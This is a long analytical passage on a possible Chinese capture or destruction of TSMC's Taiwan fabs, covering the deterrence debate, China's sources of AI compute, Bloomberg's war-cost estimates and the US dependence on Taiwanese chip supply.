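The Council on Foreign Relations calls the threat unnecessary because the United States could stop the fabs by withholding support. It also thinks the threat would do harm, because China's foreign minister was already accusing Washington of a secret plan to destroy Taiwan and such talk could make Taiwanese people less willing to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's armed forces would need chips for their own missiles.

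Others doubted that the threat would change Beijing's mind. Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued that losing the chip industry would be minor compared with the other economic damage from a war. Cliff (2022) largely agreed in *Broken Nest*, a War College podcast about the article. China would probably lose its exports to the United States and Japan, which alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy. Cliff still thought that anything that made an invasion more damaging to China would help a little to deter one.

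McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replied that telling China it could not run the fabs was almost an invitation to take them. He argued that Chinese engineers would probably find a "good enough" way to operate them in time, as they had with DUV lithography. He also criticised Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, who opposed destroying TSMC because she expected it to cause $2 trillion of damage in the first year. He took this to mean she would want America to keep buying chips from an occupied Taiwan. That may read too much into her remark, but the same economic damage would create pressure against an embargo on those chips.

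Much of this dispute depends on q, the chance that China captures the fabs in working order. In the earlier invented example, working fabs are worth 80 points to China and losing them is worth −80. If q is 5%, guaranteeing the fabs' destruction lowers the chip part of Beijing's payoff by only 8 points, from −72 to −80. If q is 30%, it lowers the payoff by 48 points, from −32 to −80. McKinney's proposal would make sense if captured fabs were fairly likely to run. The evidence suggests they aren't, so the threat would add little deterrence relative to the distrust it would cause.

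A remote shut-off has most of the advantages and fewer of the drawbacks. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded, and that the Dutch government had simulated an invasion to assess the risks. McKinney welcomed the shut-off because it destroys nothing and involves a third party, which makes the threat more credible. He warned that the command might not get through if the war cut Taiwan's communications. The shut-off Bloomberg described covers only EUV machines, so it would not affect older processes that use only DUV.

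Destroying the fabs still has supporters. The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict* reported in December 2024 that Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump had just nominated as the Pentagon's policy chief, had repeatedly argued for destroying them if China invaded. Even an unannounced American plan to do so would give Beijing another reason to doubt that it could capture the fabs intact.

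### What could China gain if the fabs never restarted?

China could learn a lot from TSMC's staff and records. SMIC's yield on advanced wafers is far below TSMC's, partly because of TSMC's use of EUV lithography and partly because of its years of finding out why dies fail. If TSMC's engineers helped SMIC raise its yield from an estimated 23% to 46%, SMIC would get twice as many working dies from the same wafers without buying new machines.

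TSMC's equipment would also be useful to China. SMIC already knows how to operate DUV scanners like TSMC's, and China could use them as replacements or strip them for parts. TSMC's EUV scanners, which cost about $250 million each and weigh around 180 tons according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, would be new to Chinese fabs. The engineers behind China's EUV prototype had to salvage parts from older machines. With TSMC's complete scanners, they could study how the parts fit together and take spares for testing, even if the scanners never ran again.

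But such knowledge turns into chips slowly. More than a year after the prototype was completed, it still hadn't produced a working chip. Someone who has built a scanner can explain what a mirror must do, but China also needs a company that can make the mirror.

China can also recruit chip engineers without going to war, and it has already hired people from ASML and Taiwan's chip industry. Defense Priorities sees this recruitment and the drive for self-sufficiency as a sign that Beijing isn't planning to gain its chip industry by conquest. That seems right, though Beijing would act in much the same way if it wanted to keep conquest as an option too.

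At a rough guess, captured people and equipment could bring SMIC's progress forward by one to three years. They would probably help Chinese scanner makers less, because those firms also need better suppliers. This gain matters because neither a remote shut-off nor an embargo would prevent it. Evacuating engineers would prevent more of it, but Yadav and Reason consider an evacuation unlikely. The organisers would have to identify the irreplaceable people, and those people would have to be willing to return if needed.

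As SMIC improves, it can make better use of what TSMC's engineers know, but it also has less left to learn from them. China's gain from their knowledge may well be near its peak now, when SMIC can run an advanced process but most of the dies it makes are defective.

### Could better Chinese tools make capture more attractive?

Making more chips affects China's motive to capture TSMC's fabs differently from making more chipmaking tools and materials. If SMIC expands with imported scanners, China needs TSMC's fabs less but is no better able to run them. If Chinese companies learn to service EUV scanners and make advanced photoresist, captured fabs become easier to restart.

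In the same invented example, working fabs are worth 80 points to China when it meets 20% of its own chip needs and 40 points when it meets 60%. If q stays at 5%, China's expected gain from capture falls from 4 points to 2. If better tools raise q to 10%, the gain stays at 4. If they raise q to 15%, the gain rises to 6, so China would have more reason to seize the fabs even though they would be worth half as much to it.

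China may eventually be able to keep captured TSMC factories running, which would give it more reason to seize them, but that is probably a long way off. The AI Futures Project expects China to use its own EUV machines on a large commercial scale only in the late 2030s. By then China could equip new factories at home, so capturing TSMC's would mostly save it time and money. The risk may be greatest somewhat earlier. Maintaining an EUV machine is easier than building one, so for a few years China might be able to maintain TSMC's machines but not yet make enough of its own.

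### Has anyone in China proposed taking TSMC?

The best-known proposal to seize TSMC came from Chen Wenling, chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group overseen by China's main economic planning agency. In a May 2022 speech, she said China must recover Taiwan and "we must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia (The Japan Times, 2022). According to Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, she also wanted to slow opponents' efforts to cut China's supply chains. The news site Guancha published the speech and wrote in its headline that China could not let TSMC move to the United States.

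eeNews Europe suggested that the speech could be a diplomatic warning to Washington and an answer to McKinney and Harris. That is plausible. Chen made the proposal conditional on sanctions, and a threat to take TSMC might discourage Washington from imposing them. But her plan had an obvious weakness, because the same sanctions would stop the supplies that TSMC's fabs need.

McKinney cites one other example, a December 2022 article about peaceful unification in which the columnist Chen Feng called Taiwan's chip industry a possible "springboard" for China's economic transformation. McKinney concedes that such statements may not settle the matter.

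These two statements deserve little weight as evidence of policy because both come from commentators, date from 2022, and don't explain how captured fabs would get parts. They do show that some influential people in China see TSMC as worth capturing. Beijing may privately agree. Governments rarely publish their reasons for a possible war, so the lack of official statements is only weak evidence that Beijing disagrees.

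In March 2022, Cliff argued that China already had nearly all the material benefits of unification through trade and travel, so Taiwan's value to Beijing was almost entirely symbolic. That has been less true of chips since October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI processors to China. In theory, capturing TSMC would now give China a source of processors it can't freely buy.

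### How likely is China to capture working fabs?

No one can measure q, but it can be estimated by multiplying two probabilities. The chance that TSMC's advanced lines would be repairable after an invasion and still have enough of their staff might be 20–40%. If so, the chance that China could obtain or replace the missing foreign supplies within two years might be 5–25%. That puts q at 1–10%. The chance would be higher over ten years, as McKinney argues, but the captured processes would be old by then.

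China could gain control of TSMC without invading Taiwan. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese military pressure cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion, followed by an offer to buy 51% of the company with credit from a Chinese state fund. At that price the stake would cost about $153 billion. The fabs would be undamaged, and most of the engineers would still be at work. Foreign suppliers could still refuse to deal with the new owner, but governments might find it harder to agree on an embargo after a formal sale than after an invasion.

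| Case | Chance of useful production within two years (rough estimate) |
|---|---|
| TSMC's EUV lines after an invasion | 1–10% |
| TSMC's older, DUV-only lines after an invasion | 10–30% |
| TSMC's EUV lines after a coerced purchase | 15–40% |

All these ranges are below one half, the level above which greater self-sufficiency would make action less attractive in the simplest version of the payoff model. If q is 5%, raising self-sufficiency from 20% to 60% reduces China's expected gain from capture by 2 points and its expected loss from destruction by 38. Chinese chip progress therefore weakens the motive to seize the fabs, but much less than it weakens the restraint created by the risk of destroying them.

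AI processors are a partial exception, because export controls leave China little Taiwanese supply to lose. A coerced purchase is another, because with a q of 40% the two effects come closer to cancelling out. The same increase in self-sufficiency then reduces the expected gain by 16 points and the expected loss by 24.

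## What would China lose if TSMC's factories were destroyed?

China would lose fairly little AI compute, because Beijing limits imports of Nvidia chips and Washington limits what Chinese companies can buy or rent. Losing the chips in phones, PCs and cars would hurt much more, since China assembles so many of these goods for export. A war would also cut trade, block shipping and frighten investors. In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated China's total loss at 11% of GDP in the first year of a war with the United States. At a rough guess, better domestic chipmaking could prevent 10–30% of that loss if war came in the mid-2030s, and less if it came sooner.

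### Nvidia's share of chips and its share of compute

Nvidia sold more AI accelerators in China than any other company in the first half of 2026, but its lead was shrinking. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% in a year to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

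Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The same article cites a forecast by the broker Bernstein that Nvidia's share would drop to about 8% in 2026. That forecast looks too low compared with IDC's figures, unless Bernstein was measuring something other than units.

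IDC counts every accelerator equally, regardless of speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so it is one H100-equivalent. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with earlier export rules, is about 0.15. Huawei's accelerators average about 0.59 for 2026, based on Epoch AI's production estimates. How much computing power Nvidia supplied relative to Huawei therefore depends on which chips Nvidia sold.

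| Average Nvidia chip, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia's total, first half of 2026 | Huawei's total | Nvidia's total divided by Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (all H200s) | 678,000 | 336,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 339,000 | 336,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 (all H20s) | 102,000 | 336,000 | 0.3 |

Nvidia could have supplied anywhere from less than a third as much compute as Huawei to twice as much. The higher figure is unlikely because the first officially approved H200s reached Chinese buyers only in August. Huawei may therefore already supply more new compute inside China than Nvidia, even though Huawei ships fewer chips.

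Buyers care about memory speed and software as well as peak arithmetic. ABC News reports that analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. The comparison is fair for memory speed, which is 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT and 4.8 for the H200, but the H200 does about twice as much arithmetic per second and has much better software.

### Beijing's limits on the H200

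The United States barred exports of the H200 to China until 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved customers. Beijing then held up the purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

Beijing began to relent in July 2026. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported that the government would let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. Analysts thought Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of chips for training advanced models while Chinese manufacturers caught up. In August the government approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

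By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 Nvidia chips each, while about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. These figures come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Total approvals might stay below 200,000, and officials wanted companies to keep using Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

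The chips already in Hong Kong would soften the loss of TSMC. They amount to 600,000 H100-equivalents, about two thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing could let them into the mainland once it decided that it needed compute more than it needed to protect Huawei's market.

Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips than they can get. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bars from China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

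Some of that demand has moved to weaker chips. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card did only a quarter of an H100's arithmetic, the order would add 750,000 H100-equivalents, not much less than Huawei's output for the year. China's dependence on Nvidia could grow again even if Beijing keeps most H200s out, provided that Nvidia can deliver the cards and Beijing lets them in.

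### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips by renting time on machines in other countries. One supplier, the Singapore company Megaspeed, serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

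A new American rule restricts this business. BIS (2026), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, suppliers of advanced chips have needed a licence since November 19, 2026 if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule applies worldwide.

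The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, a small number for a company training a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work across linked buildings.

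Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until February 17, 2027. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, though American-owned operators are exempt from that requirement. How much rented compute China loses will depend on how many licences Washington grants.

Beijing keeps most H200s out of the mainland, and Washington makes it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips elsewhere. Both policies reduce the compute available to China in peacetime, so it would have less to lose in a war.

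| Source of China's AI compute | Approximate size, in H100-equivalents | What would happen if TSMC's factories were destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 1.1 million made in 2026 | Little direct effect once the stock of TSMC dies is gone |
| Nvidia chips shipped to China | 200,000 to 1.4 million a year, at the first-half rate | Nearly all new supply would stop |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 in stock | No effect |
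| Nvidia chips rented abroad | Uncertain | Existing machines would keep running, but operators could add few new ones |

Chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working, but China would add new compute more slowly. It might lose access to rented compute sooner than it lost the use of those chips, because chips would be scarce everywhere and Washington could order operators to drop their Chinese customers.

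### Phones, PCs, cars and exports

China also depends on Taiwan for a wide range of other chips. TSMC's sales to customers based in China, about $10 billion in 2024 or roughly a tenth of its revenue, understate this dependence because TSMC assigns each sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters. An iPhone processor counts as American revenue even if Apple's suppliers put it into a phone in China.

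Import figures better reflect China's dependence. The Council on Foreign Relations put China's chip imports at more than $400 billion a year around 2023 (*Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*). If Taiwan's share was 36%, the figure Domino Theory gave in 2024, China was buying about $145 billion of Taiwanese chips a year. That includes chips from Taiwan's other manufacturers, and a war would probably stop some of that supply too.

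Even $145 billion understates what China would lose, because a factory can't finish a product that lacks one essential chip. Supply-chain specialists call such a part a "golden screw". Suppose a phone sells for $300 and has a $40 processor. Without the processor, the assembler loses a $300 sale, and the makers of the screen, battery and case lose their orders.

The most detailed estimates of these losses come from a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, which Insurance Journal (2026) republished in full. Bloomberg estimates that losing Taiwan's factories would remove 62% of the world's supply of the most advanced processors and 31% of less advanced chips. It assumes that manufacturers that use these chips would cut production in the same proportion, so a blockade of Taiwan would reduce output of smartphones and similar electronics by 60%, and of cars and home electronics by 30%.

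Phones would be the worst affected. Bloomberg's analysts expect global sales to fall by as much as 80% once shops and distributors run out of stock. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, and much of the assembly work it would cancel is in China. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor would struggle too, since TSMC makes most of the processors they buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Huawei would do better because SMIC makes its phone chips.

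SMIC couldn't quickly make enough chips for the others. Nikkei's sources put China's output at under 20,000 advanced wafers a month, and one wafer holds about 310 working Kirin processors at the defect rate in Epoch AI's example. If China used all those wafers for phone processors and none for AI chips, it could make about 74 million a year. Chinese consumers buy roughly 280 million phones a year, and Chinese factories make many more for export.

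PCs would be less affected. Intel makes more than 70% of their processors, so Bloomberg expects PC revenue to fall by 30–40%. Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips carmakers use worldwide. Battery-electric cars mostly use chips of 28 nanometres or larger, which many other factories can make, but their automated-driving computers often need processors of 5 nanometres or smaller.

China is strongest in these older chips, with 32% of the world's capacity. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China stops exporting them and keeps them for its own factories. Chip-dependent industries outside China then cut output by 65–75%, but China's chip shortfall is only 30%. Keeping its older chips at home would thus protect China's carmakers and appliance makers far more than extra Ascend production would.

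### The cost of a war

Bloomberg's war scenario adds trade disruption and a financial panic to the chip shortage. All trade between China and the United States stops, American allies impose 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and fighting disrupts ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. The financial panic is similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bloomberg then uses data on trade between industries to estimate how the damage spreads, for example from carmakers to steelmakers.

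Bloomberg estimates that a war would reduce world GDP by $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, in the first year. China's GDP would fall by 11%, or about $2.2 trillion given an economy of roughly $20 trillion. That is about a fifth of the world's loss. In a blockade without a wider war, China would lose 8.9% of its GDP and the world 5.3%, so China would bear about 30% of the total loss. Bloomberg considers a full blockade unlikely and thinks one would end well before the full year assumed in its estimate.

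These estimates are rough, and Bloomberg's figure for the cost of a war has changed a lot. The Day published Bloomberg's 2024 estimate in *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. In June 2026, Leonard wrote in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* that Germany would lose about 14% of its GDP, roughly twice the share that China or the United States would lose.

| Bloomberg estimate | Change in China's GDP in a war | Change in China's GDP in a blockade |
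|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −16.7% | −8.9% |
| February 2026 | −11% | −8.9% |
| June 2026 | About −7% (implied) | Not given |

The fall in the middle column doesn't show that China has become less vulnerable. In the war scenario, China decides to keep its own chips, which probably explains part of the fall from 16.7% to 11%. Leonard doesn't explain the further fall to about 7%. Bloomberg's February model used trade data from 2022 and chip capacity from 2024, so it could hardly have reflected SMIC's recent growth. The estimate for a blockade hasn't changed.

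In *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, based on work from 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group added up the business that would be at risk on the first day of a blockade. Companies that depend on Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion of revenue a year, assuming revenue falls in proportion to the share of chips that come from TSMC. Another $565 billion of trade with Taiwan would be at risk, along with more than $270 billion of China's trade with the rest of the world, because banks would stop financing it.

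Rhodium's total of "well over two trillion dollars" measures economic activity at risk, while Bloomberg's $10.6 trillion measures lost GDP. Rhodium's figure also leaves out sanctions, fighting and knock-on effects, so the two aren't comparable. Rhodium doesn't calculate China's share, but it notes that China is the largest exporter of electronics and the leading producer of automotive goods, so the shortage would seriously disrupt Chinese manufacturing.

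About $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait each year, including a third of all China's imports, according to a CSIS study described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). The strait carries oil, coal, gas and metal ores, as well as goods moving between southern China and ports such as Shanghai and Tianjin. Sending those goods from Guangzhou to Tianjin can cost about three times as much by land as by sea, and moving them all by land could overwhelm inland transport. Bloomberg expects COSCO, China's largest shipping line, to lose about two thirds of its revenue in a war.

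**Finance.** By Rhodium's count, foreign investors held more than $1 trillion of bonds and shares in China in mid-2022. They would sell many of these, and Chinese savers would try to move money abroad. CSIS's *Scared Strait* predicts that the market reaction to a war would initially do far more damage than financial sanctions. China would therefore suffer some of these losses even if other governments couldn't agree on a response.

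**Sanctions and exports.** China's exports are worth about 20% of its GDP, twice the American share, according to Taipei Times (2026). Rhodium analysts Logan Wright and Charlie Vest argue that losing foreign customers would hurt China more than in the past, because its property sector is weak and it relies more on exports for growth. They also think Beijing would face a dilemma, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwan invasion would bring severe economic pain for China*, because it would want Taiwan to believe that it was ready to escalate and investors to believe that business would soon return to normal.

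Rhodium and the Atlantic Council (2023) found that severe sanctions on China by the G7 group of rich democracies could disrupt more than $3 trillion of trade and financial flows. The G7 countries would bear some of the losses themselves, so they might hesitate to impose such sanctions. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, considers China one of the few countries that could withstand substantial American sanctions and retaliate. The 50% allied tariffs in Bloomberg's model may therefore be too high.

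The model is also too optimistic because it leaves out damage to mainland fabs. It assumes that neither China nor the United States strikes the other's territory. A war that spread to the mainland could greatly reduce China's domestic chip production when China most needed it.

### How much of this could self-sufficiency prevent?

Domestic chips could prevent some of the shortage, but they can't replace lost customers, reopen shipping lanes or restore investors' confidence. They may also prevent less of the economic loss than the size of the shortage suggests. Bloomberg estimates how far each industry's output would fall because of missing chips and how far because of lost exports, and counts only the larger fall. Where lost exports cause the larger fall, having more chips wouldn't reduce the estimated loss.

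Suppose missing chips alone would reduce a phone maker's output by 60%, and lost exports alone would reduce it by 40%. Its output falls by 60%, the larger of the two losses. If Chinese chips then halve the shortage, missing chips alone would reduce output by only 30%, but output still falls by 40% because the foreign customers are gone. Halving the shortage therefore saves 20 percentage points of output instead of 30, and eliminating it would save no more.

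Bloomberg doesn't publish separate totals for chips and trade, so the split below is a rough estimate. Bloomberg says the chip shortage causes most of the damage in a blockade, which implies that the shortage alone would cost China at least 4.5% of its GDP. In a war, China's decision to keep its older chips would reduce that loss somewhat. The AI figure starts from the $35 billion RTX order, which is nearly 0.2% of GDP, and allows for AI services being worth more than the chips they run on.

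| Part of the loss | First-year loss, % of GDP | What better domestic chipmaking might save by the mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|
| New AI compute | 0.1–0.5 | Most of it |
| Other chips, and the goods that need them | 3–6 | 1–3 points |
| Lost trade, shipping, finance and sanctions | 5–8 | Almost nothing |

China's loss would be about 1–3 points smaller, out of 11, if Chinese fabs met something like the 66% of advanced wafer demand that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2035. Other chips account for nearly all of that reduction. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, explaining Bloomberg's 2024 model, noted that a key uncertainty is how much of Taiwan's output other factories could replace. That uncertainty applies to Chinese fabs too.

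Self-sufficiency as Goldman measures it would protect China better if an earthquake destroyed TSMC's factories than if China started a war this decade. China could still import photoresist and machine parts after an earthquake, but in a war, sanctions would probably leave its fabs short of both within a year.

Over several years, though, chips would matter more than the first-year figures suggest. Ships can return to the strait soon after the fighting stops, but replacing TSMC's factories would take years. Suppose the chip shortage costs China 4% of a year's GDP in each of three years, while everything else costs 7% in the first year and 2% in each of the next two. The shortage would then cost 12% of a year's GDP in total, compared with 11% for everything else. Chinese fabs that kept running would be worth much more over that period, because they could expand while the rest of the world was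 still rebuilding.

### Would Beijing count AI at more than its price?

One objection to focusing on AI chips is that they are too small a part of China's loss to influence a decision about war. If China lost 0.3% of GDP from missing AI compute and 10.7% from everything else, its leaders would have to weigh each dollar lost from missing compute about 35 times as heavily as each dollar of other losses for the two to matter equally.

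China's leaders might give AI more weight than economists do. Military planning, intelligence and weapons development can all depend on AI, and GDP hardly measures their value. Leaders also accept large economic losses for political goals. *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a Rhodium Group report with the German Marshall Fund, examines how a failed attack would affect China. In its most severe scenario, China withdraws after losing about 100,000 troops. The report warns that Xi Jinping might still attack if he thought doing nothing would be worse for him, particularly if he believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently.

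That is a good reason to doubt that economic losses alone would stop Beijing, but it concerns the value of Taiwan, not of compute. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is more direct evidence of how much it values compute. It has left 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong while Chinese companies pay three times last year's price for the few on sale. It evidently thinks building up Huawei is worth giving up a great deal of compute now. It made an exception for training advanced models, so it cares about AI, but it has been willing to wait for more compute.

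A government that valued AI very highly would also lose less from TSMC's destruction than it might expect. Domestic production probably supplies more than half of the new AI compute China installs, and China could use the H200s in Hong Kong to cover much of the first year's shortfall. It has no comparable reserve to replace lost phone processors or export customers.

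## What would American and allied AI developers lose?

American and allied AI developers would lose most of their supply of new chips. Taiwan probably makes more than 90% of the processor wafers for American AI accelerators and does an even larger share of the advanced packaging. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes some Nvidia dies, but they still go to Taiwan for packaging. Samsung and Intel could replace little of this within two years. Existing data centres would keep running, so the main loss would be growth in computing capacity. China would catch up only if the outage lasted several years and its own chip production kept growing quickly, and a war would probably prevent that growth.

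### How much of the supply passes through Taiwan?

Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Both companies also buy Nvidia's GPUs. TSMC makes all three. When an analyst asked about demand for different kinds of AI processor in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei replied that "all of them are in TSMC". An AI developer that spreads its work across Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips therefore still depends on TSMC to make them all.

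These companies don't publish how much of their supply comes from Taiwan, so the percentages below are rough estimates.

| Accelerator | Processor wafers | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | TSMC in Taiwan, with some in Arizona | Almost all in Taiwan |
| Google TPUs | TSMC, almost all in Taiwan | Almost all in Taiwan |
| Amazon Trainium | TSMC, almost all in Taiwan | Almost all in Taiwan |
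| AMD Instinct | TSMC, almost all in Taiwan | Almost all in Taiwan |
| All American accelerators | 90–95% in Taiwan | 95% or more in Taiwan |

Most HBM comes from South Korea, but some of it depends on Taiwan. Each stack sits on a base die, which handles communication between the memory and the processor. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists these base dies among the products that use the company's 3-nanometre process. Samsung can make its own, so a TSMC shutdown would reduce the supply of HBM but not end it.

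There is little spare capacity anywhere. Wei said in July that the gap between demand and supply was "very big", and that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. Stratechery reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors in late 2025 that they could not meet demand for AI computing. If TSMC stopped, these companies would already be short of computing capacity when they began competing for the remaining chips.

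### What can Arizona make?

TSMC's first Arizona fab has been producing chips in volume since late 2024. In *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, Saleem (2026) reported in July that the fab had made some of the first American dies for Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and that TSMC was flying them to Taiwan for packaging. Without Taiwan's packaging plants, those dies would be useless until someone else could package them.

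The other Arizona plants are at much earlier stages. Most of the details below come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), but the third fab's equipment date and the fourth fab's status come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Arizona plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
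| Second fab | 3 nm | Installing equipment; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16, the next process | Equipment due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Not given | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Not given | Construction began on December 4, 2026; no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction; no opening date |

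张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, gives the third-quarter date for the second fab. TSMC originally planned to start production there in 2028. It moved the date forward because American customers urged it to, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

Packaging is the most important gap. If the packaging plant takes two to three years to build, as Wei says a fab does, it could open in 2028 or 2029. The American company Amkor is also building a packaging plant in Arizona and, as of October 2025, expected to begin production in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico with its own EMIB technology, which connects dies through small silicon bridges. Wei said he welcomed a newer version of EMIB because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers. But a chip designed for CoWoS needs a new package design and a good deal of testing before it can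 use EMIB, so Intel's lines would help only to a limited extent in the first months.

Once packaging is available, Arizona could supply more AI chips than its present output suggests. According to GeekRadar, Apple says the first fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If those chips average 100 square millimetres and the process has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, Apple's order would use about 170,000 wafers a year. Those wafers could instead supply enough good dies for roughly 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs, each of which needs two dies of 800 square millimetres. If Apple's chips average only 50 square millimetres, the figure is about 1.2 million GPUs.

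That is between a fifth and two fifths of Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026. The calculation is crude. Apple would lose its chips, and the chips produced would be Blackwells, while Nvidia is moving to the faster Rubin. But the calculation suggests that for the next two years, packaging would limit American production in an emergency more than wafers would.

Arizona will account for about 30% of TSMC's production at 2 nanometres and finer once the announced fabs are complete, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. America could still have more to lose by then, because TSMC's total capacity could also grow. Suppose TSMC has 100 units of leading-edge capacity today, 95 of them in Taiwan. If the total grows to 300 and Arizona has 30%, Taiwan has 210. A shutdown there would then remove more than twice as many units as it would now, though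 90 would be left instead of 5.

TSMC is still expanding mainly in Taiwan, where it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. The newer schedules give little reason to change that estimate.

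### Could Samsung and Intel take over?

Samsung and Intel both have fabs in the United States and have won some business. In July 2025 Elon Musk confirmed that Samsung's new Texas factory would make Tesla's AI6 chip under a $16.5 billion contract. Intel began volume production on 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona later that year, mainly for its own processors. Neither had become a large supplier of data-centre accelerators to other companies.

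Together they had only about half as many EUV machines as TSMC in 2022. If they could free a fifth of those machines for new AI orders, that would replace about a tenth of TSMC's EUV capacity. This estimate is rough because the comparison is four years old and Samsung also uses EUV to make memory. Most of Samsung's fabs are in South Korea, where a wider war could interrupt production or shipping.

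Moving a design also takes a long time, because a TSMC design won't work in another company's fab. Each manufacturer has its own rules for how wide a wire must be and how close two transistors can sit. Engineers have to rebuild the chip from the new manufacturer's standard circuits, including the sensitive ones that communicate with HBM. They then make test chips, and each round takes a dozen weeks or more in the fab. If the redesign takes a year, two rounds of test chips take eight months, and raising yield and volume takes six to twelve months, the first large shipments arrive 26 to 32 months after the redesign begins.

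Wei gave a longer estimate on the July call, saying that changing manufacturer takes about five years from choosing a technology to producing in volume. He has an interest in making customers think it is hard to leave. His figure also includes time to prepare new capacity, which a customer moving to an existing production line might avoid. Two to three years seems a reasonable estimate for an emergency, and companies that had already tested their designs at Samsung or Intel could move faster.

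Few companies have paid to arrange for a second manufacturer in case TSMC's factories stop. Stratechery explains that companies trying another manufacturer risk a slower chip, a late product and worse service to guard against a war that may never happen. It expects TSMC's customers to support a second manufacturer mainly because TSMC can't make enough chips, with protection against a war as a side benefit.

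Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, won't provide an independent alternative soon either. TSMC is discussing whether to use capacity there, but Wei said in October that TSMC would have to run the factory.

### How long would recovery take?

How long the shortage would last depends largely on whether the Taiwanese fabs survive. After a short blockade that left them undamaged, TSMC could probably restore much of its output within months, though it might have to scrap wafers that were in production when power or chemicals ran out. If the fabs were destroyed, replacing them would take years.

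| Source of new chips | When it could make a substantial difference (rough estimate) |
|---|---|
| Finished chips already outside Taiwan | Immediately, for one to three months |
| Arizona dies with new packaging at Intel or elsewhere | 1–2 years |
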